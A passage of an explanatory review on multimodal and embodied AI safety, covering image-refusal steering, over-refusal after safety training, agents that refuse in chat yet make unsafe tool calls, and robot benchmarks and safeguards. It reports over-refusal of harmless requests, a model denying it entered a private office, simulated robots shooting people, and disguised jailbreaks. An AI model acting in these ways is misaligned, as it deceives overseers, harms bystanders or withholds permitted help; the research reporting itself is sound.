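If safety training consists mostly of text, a model may learn to link refusal with harmful wording instead of with harm. That would explain why typed requests had much more influence than pictures, and why models missed a risk that was only audible. It also fits Li and colleagues' finding that refusal depended largely on a small part of the network identified with text, while they found no similarly small part for harmful images. But it doesn't explain why LLaVA-CoT obeyed a safety instruction when requests were typed but not when the same words appeared in an image.

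Models may also comply because they don't recognise the harm in an image, which is plausible when the picture is ambiguous or the model's vision is weak. This can't be the whole explanation, because D'Incà and colleagues found that models distinguish harmful images from harmless ones internally, even when they answer both. A signal taken entirely from text requests helped separate the harmful images from the harmless ones after the researchers corrected for the general effect of having an image in the input.

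A third possible cause is the general effect of images on a model's internal vectors. D'Incà and colleagues found that images shifted these vectors in a direction associated with refusal, whether or not the images were harmful, and that this hid the smaller difference between harmful and harmless images. But a shift towards refusal should make models refuse too often, and the unmodified models refused almost no harmless images. The shift therefore better explains why a simple attempt to strengthen refusal goes wrong than why models comply with harmful requests.

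These explanations can all be true of the same model. Text-only training would do little to teach it to refuse based on what it recognises in an image, and the shift could make this harder to learn.

Whether a model answers in text or speech may also matter. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) points out that a listener can't skim a spoken reply as a reader can skim text. A voice model that keeps its replies short may have to leave out a warning, an acknowledgement of distress or a clear instruction to get help. It could then give less protection in speech than in text, even if it recognises the danger equally well in both.

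### Can developers transfer refusal without refusing harmless requests?

D'Incà and colleagues used their finding to build a defence called MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), which needs no unsafe images and no further training. MARS learns from text how a model's internal vectors differ between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. It subtracts the average vector for plain, randomly coloured images to remove the general effect of having an image. If the result resembles a refused text request, MARS moves the model towards refusal.

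They tested MARS by asking five models to caption harmless and unsafe images.

| Model | Harmless images refused, without → with MARS | Unsafe images refused, without → with MARS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% → 1.3% | 18.2% → 43.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% → 7.3% | 0.2% → 68.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5% → 10.3% | 11.2% → 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.2% → 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% → 0.6% | 22.9% → 51.1% |

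Text refusals clearly contain information that is useful for images. The correction for the general effect was essential, because without it Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the harmless images. The test may exaggerate the need for refusal, since describing an unsafe image isn't always harmful. A content moderator, for instance, may need an accurate description of a violent photograph.

After MARS, Qwen3.5 refused very few harmless photographs, but its accuracy on the general test MMMU fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. The other four models' MMMU scores barely changed. MARS also raised the refusal rate for unsafe videos paired with harmless-sounding text, from 28.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% for InternVL3.5. That test included no harmless videos, so it doesn't measure over-refusal.

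Training on unsafe multimodal examples can prevent nearly all of the jailbreaks in a test, but it often makes the model refuse many more harmless requests. Yousaf and colleagues compared several training methods on LLaVA-CoT. The harmless requests in their tests contained words or images that might look sensitive, so over-refusal would be less common in ordinary use.

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
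|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 58.1% | 30.7% |
| MSR-Align | 11.7% | 59.6% |
| Think-in-Safety | 2.8% | 71.7% |
| VLGuard | 0.5% | 93.2% |
| Self-Guided Safety Alignment | 1.7% | 55.9% |

After Think-in-Safety training, the model refused to say whether the word "Shoot!!" was safe beside a picture of a basketball game. Its reasoning mentioned the basketball, but it refused because the word could also be violent. Its average score on ordinary visual question answering tests fell only from 61.5% to 61.1% after the training, so those tests hardly revealed the problem.

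MSR-Align and Think-in-Safety train a model on reasoning written by another model. Yousaf and colleagues suspected that this also teaches the other model's threshold for refusing. In their method, Self-Guided Safety Alignment, the model writes its own training examples. For an unsafe request, it drafts its reasoning, revises it with guidance about the harm, then writes an answer with separate guidance about how to respond. For a harmless request, it answers without guidance.

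With guidance for the reasoning but not the answer, 29.9% of jailbreaks still succeeded after training, compared with 1.7% for the full method. Reasoning about the harm was evidently not enough to produce a refusal. The full method refused fewer harmless requests than Think-in-Safety, but nearly twice as many as the original model. On a second model, R1-OneVision, its over-refusal rate was 58.7%, compared with 69.5% for Think-in-Safety, but more jailbreaks succeeded (2.6% compared with 1.3%).

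## Does a safe answer in words lead to a safe action?

Refusal tests usually score what a model writes or says, but a model that controls software or a robot can also do harm through its actions. It may refuse a harmful request in conversation, then carry out the same request when its output is an action. A request may also be harmless in itself but dangerous in a particular scene, such as "Heat the soup" when the camera shows that the soup is in a sealed tin.

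### Do models that refuse in chat also refuse to act?

The most detailed comparison of safety in words and in actions comes from research on software agents, language models that can call tools such as a function for transferring money. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, October 2026) tested five open models with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Half of the requests were harmful and half were benign, and each came in three versions: a chat message with no tools, a message with tools available, and a message with tools and added pressure to comply. Fixed rules classified a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected data or left out a required approval.

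If $R$ is the set of harmful requests that a model refused in chat, the main measure is

$$\Delta = \frac{|\{t \in R : \text{the matching tool call is unsafe}\}|}{|R|}.$$

Because $\Delta$ counts only requests that the model had refused in chat, a model can't get a high score just by refusing little.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | $\Delta$ with tools | $\Delta$ with tools and pressure |
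|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

The widest gap was 66%, for Qwen3-14B under pressure. It refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, then made unsafe tool calls on about 190 of those. Llama refused just as often in chat, but its gap with tools was less than half of Qwen's, so the chat refusal rate is a poor guide to how a model will act.

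Command R has a low score, but it seems to have avoided harm mainly by making few tool calls. It called a tool on 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Even on benign requests, it called tools only 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama.

The tool versions named particular tools, so some of the gap between them and the chat versions may come from the wording rather than the kind of output. An experimenter could check this by sending the tool-style wording to a model that has no tools. Repeating the chat requests would also help, since a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time. All five models are fairly small or old, and current commercial agents may behave better.

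A safety reminder in the system prompt narrowed every model's gap. Gemma's fell from 25% with a neutral prompt to 3%, but Qwen's fell only from 63% to 39%.

### Does a weaker refusal signal explain the gap?

Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' internal vectors. They took the average difference between the vectors for harmful and benign chat requests, and used a prompt's position along that direction as its refusal signal. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were available. In all five, prompts that led to an unsafe tool call had a weaker signal than prompts that didn't in 76% to 86% of pairwise comparisons.

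They then restored the signal to its level in chat. This stopped 13% of Llama's unsafe calls, 20% of Mistral's, 24% of Qwen's, 34% of Command R's and 90% of Gemma's, though Gemma had made few to begin with. In most of the cases that changed, the model made no call instead of a safer one. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal therefore has some influence on whether a model acts, but little on how safely it acts.

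The direction also probably does not represent refusal in every model. Removing it made Command R, Mistral and Llama refuse fewer harmful chat requests, as expected, but it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. In those two models, the direction may represent some other difference between harmful and benign requests.

Strengthening the signal beyond its normal level didn't give a usable defence either. The strongest setting at which Qwen still wrote coherently cut its unsafe tool calls from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but also cut its tool use on benign requests from 66% to 48%.

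### Can a model that outputs only movement decline?

A software agent can always answer in words instead of calling a tool, but many VLAs can't. π0.7 outputs chunks of movement, so it could decline a harmful instruction only by holding still or moving away. Training on demonstrations won't teach it to hold still if none of them shows a robot doing so after a harmful instruction. The backbone may still encode that the instruction is harmful, because it came from a language model, but the action expert need not use that information. Similarly, π0.5 could locate a moved object and still reach for its old place.

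An observer would also struggle to recognise such a refusal. A robot that stops may be refusing or confused, like the arm that froze because the lemon was already in the basket.

Clumsiness can make a robot look safe. Roughly,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{completion} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

Suppose a robot attempts 90% of harmful requests but completes only 20% of its attempts, so it causes harm in 18% of cases. If better training raises its completion rate to 80%, it causes harm in 72% of cases, even though it attempts the same share of requests. OpenVLA-OFT almost never completed new tasks in familiar scenes, so it would probably pass a safety test made of unfamiliar harmful tasks. Remedies that make robots follow instructions more closely would remove this accidental protection.

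Counting attempts is therefore useful. RoboHarm, published in September 2026 by the robot-testing group Robocurve, put three models in control of real two-armed robots and asked them to do five hazardous tasks. The models were GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which are general-purpose, and MolmoAct2, a robot model. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task.

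*AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) gives an attempt rate that is hard to reconcile with the 22 refusals, which make up 7% of the trials. Either some refusals came after the robot had started, or the 97% leaves out part of the data. Both figures still suggest that refusals were rare. The general-purpose models could have declined in words, so the lack of a way to decline can't fully explain this.

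One of the tasks was to stab a baby doll. A model that recognised it as a doll might reasonably have treated the task as harmless, so attempting it is weaker evidence of unsafe behaviour than trying to put a screwdriver in a toaster.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial services that return only robot actions, running each 39 times on 13 simulated tasks that involved some danger. The Dream API caused no harm but completed only 28.2% of its runs safely. After the user mentioned a peanut allergy, it wouldn't even put down a plate as asked. PokeBot's RoboAPI caused harm in 59.0% of its runs and completed none safely, partly because it controlled the arm badly. So a service can withhold actions without giving a text reply, but the Dream API apparently did so without distinguishing safe requests from unsafe ones. Zhu and colleagues had to adapt the tasks for each service,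 and they caution that the results don't show what safety mechanisms either one contains.

### What if only the scene makes the instruction dangerous?

In *VoxSafeBench*, speech models gave safe answers when told in a note that the speaker was a child, but often did not when they had to notice this from the child's voice. Something similar happens when a model controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe and honest in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

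A written hypothetical usually states the facts that matter, while a robot has to find them in its camera images. The difference between a model's safe answers and its unsafe actions may therefore come more from failing to see or connect those facts than from losing its aversion to harm. An experimenter could test this by adding a written note, such as "a toddler is asking for the knife", while the model controls the robot. If the robot then acted safely, the model's difficulty would lie in interpreting the scene.

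Some failures don't fit that explanation. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 entered a private office and then denied it, although it knew or suspected that it had gone in. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so none of these rates predicts how often a robot would misbehave in a real home.

Zhu and colleagues built a broader test, RoboRisk, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm. General-purpose models control the arm step by step. Some instructions are harmful because of the setting, such as one to put "the item on the left" into water when the item is a phone. In other tasks the goal is safe but the obvious way to reach it isn't, as when a laptop lies between a cup of water and the coaster it should go on. A hazard can also appear partway through a task, such as when a cat jumps into the laundry basket where the robot is about to put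 a dumbbell. Other tasks depend on memory, such as a request to hand over a hot pan that the robot had earlier moved onto a wooden board.

People judged each run as harmful, safe and successful, or safe but incomplete. Runs with only potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, also counted as harmful. The share of runs judged harmful ranged from 9% for Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 77% (10 of 13) for Grok 4.7 in physical runs. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk directly over a power strip.

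The models did worst when they had to find a safer way to achieve a legitimate goal. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that models rarely plan for safety without explicit rules. Written instructions planted in the scene, similar to the note on the fridge, misled the stronger models only once.

A harm rate also includes harm caused by poor control. In simulation, GPT-6 Luna knocked over objects and collided with people, and on the physical arm Grok 4.7 hit the table and one of the cameras. The scoring can also make a clumsy model look safer than it is, because when the right response was to refuse, any run without harm counted as a safe success, even if the robot had been unable to do the task.

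Models can also take harmful actions that nobody requested. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told models to deliver a package with a simulated armed robot. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and went on with the delivery. In another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. But Opus 5.5 also put the phone in water, so a model that avoids obvious violence can still miss ordinary household dangers.

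### How well do models identify hazards when asked?

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models understand physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, describes ASIMOV-2.0, which covers common-sense facts, such as that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand a child a hot cup of coffee. This version added video in 2025. According to The Robot Report, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had the best results that year, partly because it reasoned before answering.

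Timing also matters in video, because a robot has to act before the accident. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a model selects the frame that shows imminent danger, identifies the risk as electric shock and gives 3.5 seconds as the last possible moment to intervene. This shows that the model recognised the hazard, but not that a robot under its control would act in time.

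Later versions of the ASIMOV benchmark come closer to testing action. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2 together with ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the model refuses unsafe commands and points out impossible ones, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. IT Brief UK reports that Google DeepMind calls ER 2 its safest robotics model so far on ASIMOV-2.0, but that claim compares ER 2 only with its predecessors.

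With smart glasses, the wearer carries out the action. *Safety for Whom?* pairs 2,902 spoken requests with short first-person videos and asks ten models to respond as the wearer's assistant. The requests are harmful even without the scene, but the assistant needs the video to know who or what a request refers to.

Most of the models often gave unsafe help. The smaller version of Qwen2.5-Omni did so for 87% of requests, Gemini 3 Flash for about 58%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which replied in speech, for 46%. Several models gave unsafe help more often with requests that would hurt the wearer than with those that would hurt another person in view. For Gemma 4 E4B, the rates were 62.9% and 50.7%.

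Whether a model replied in text or speech usually made little difference. MiniCPM-o 4.5 was unsafe 77.3% of the time in both, while Baichuan-Omni 1.5's unsafe rate rose from 66.2% in text to 72.9% in speech. The study also asked models what the user intended, who might be harmed and how. They often identified the harm correctly and helped anyway, so a good score on hazard questions can't replace a test of behaviour.

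### What does Google DeepMind report for Gemini Robotics 2.5?

Google DeepMind announced the VLA Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. It is meant to improve safety as well as dexterity and reliability (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). On the same day, the company released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open test of whether robot systems resist unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) explains that the best-known safety figure from the launch, 99.5% resistance to jailbreaks, is for Gemini 4 Argon, not Gemini Robotics 2.5. Argon is a general model that Google DeepMind used as a simulation engine while developing Gemini Robotics 2.5. The earlier ER 2 scored 82%. Google DeepMind didn't identify the 99.5% as a result on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, so it is unclear which test produced it.

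If the two scores come from the same test, the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 18% to 0.5%. But in RoboRisk, without added safeguards, Argon caused harm in 9% of simulated runs and 2 of 13 physical ones. Most of those tasks involved no disguised request. Resisting deception and noticing a laptop in the way are different abilities, and neither result measures the VLA that moves the robot's hands.

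Google DeepMind also tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 with Mercedes-Benz, on a humanoid robot that picked parts and packed them into kits. A Gemini Robotics ER model tracked the workflow while the VLA controlled the hands and arms, and 96% of the operations succeeded. This is good evidence of reliability on one repetitive job, but little evidence of how the system handles hazards, since a robot can pack parts correctly without encountering any.

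### Which safeguards help?

One option is to have a second model vet what the robot is about to do. Zhu and colleagues' system, LEASH, does this at three points. A fast decision model first scores the user's instruction against the current camera images and can reject the task. It then scores each action that the controlling model proposes. Finally, it checks pouring and opening the gripper, which may be irreversible, just before they happen. If it rejects an action, the controlling model has to find another way. Both models receive the same written safety rules.

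| Model controlling the arm | Harmful simulated runs, without → with LEASH | Harmful physical runs out of 13, without → with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 2 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 5 → 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 2 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 3 → 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | – | 10 → 5 |

The share of safe successes rose too, so the robots didn't avoid harm just by doing less. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the checks added about four seconds to an average run of four minutes. The physical results are less certain than the simulated ones. A robot that caused harm in one run out of five would still get through 13 runs without harm about 5% of the time.

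It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the reviewer. In simulation, the reviewer blocked about half of the tasks with unsafe goals, and the controlling model, which had the safety rules in its prompt, refused the others. A test with the rules but no reviewer would show whether the rules account for most of the benefit, but Zhu and colleagues judged further runs of this kind too expensive.

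Checking the instruction alone would be a weak safeguard for a VLA. A reviewer might rightly approve "put the cup in the sink", but the robot might then take a scene shortcut and do something else. Someone has to check the movement as well, which is harder because a model such as π0.7 outputs a rapid series of movement chunks, not a description such as "carry the cup over the laptop". Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a VLA's long skills are hard to supervise, and that their last check misses every hazard except pouring and releasing.

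Developers can also train models on hazards. The Robot Report describes the ASIMOV data as a way to improve safety as well as measure it. As with refusals of images, the risk is that a model may learn to avoid anything that resembles danger. Robots already show signs of this around people. With LEASH, four of the models succeeded safely in 11 of the 13 physical tasks, and all four failed the same two, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. The models often never began the movement, although GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had rarely declined such tasks in simulation. Training on safe handovers as well as dangerous ones might teach the difference. For a VLA, that training would have to include demonstrations of stopping and of taking a detour.

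Physical limits don't depend on the robot's understanding. Engineers can cap an arm's force and speed, keep it a set distance from people and stop it when it detects a collision. These limits apply whether a dangerous movement comes from a malicious request, a misread scene or a software fault. They work only for dangers that someone can specify in advance as a force, a speed or a distance. Zhu and colleagues point out that a robot can follow a collision-free path and still put a phone in water. It could also put a sealed tin on a stove without hitting anything.

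Some protections that look like physical limits still rely on a model's perception. Google DeepMind designs its robot models to stop when they detect a person entering their operating area, but warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". If the model fails to detect the person, the robot keeps moving unless a separate sensor stops it. Stopping can also be unsafe, since an arm that halts while holding a pan over a flame leaves the pan on the heat.
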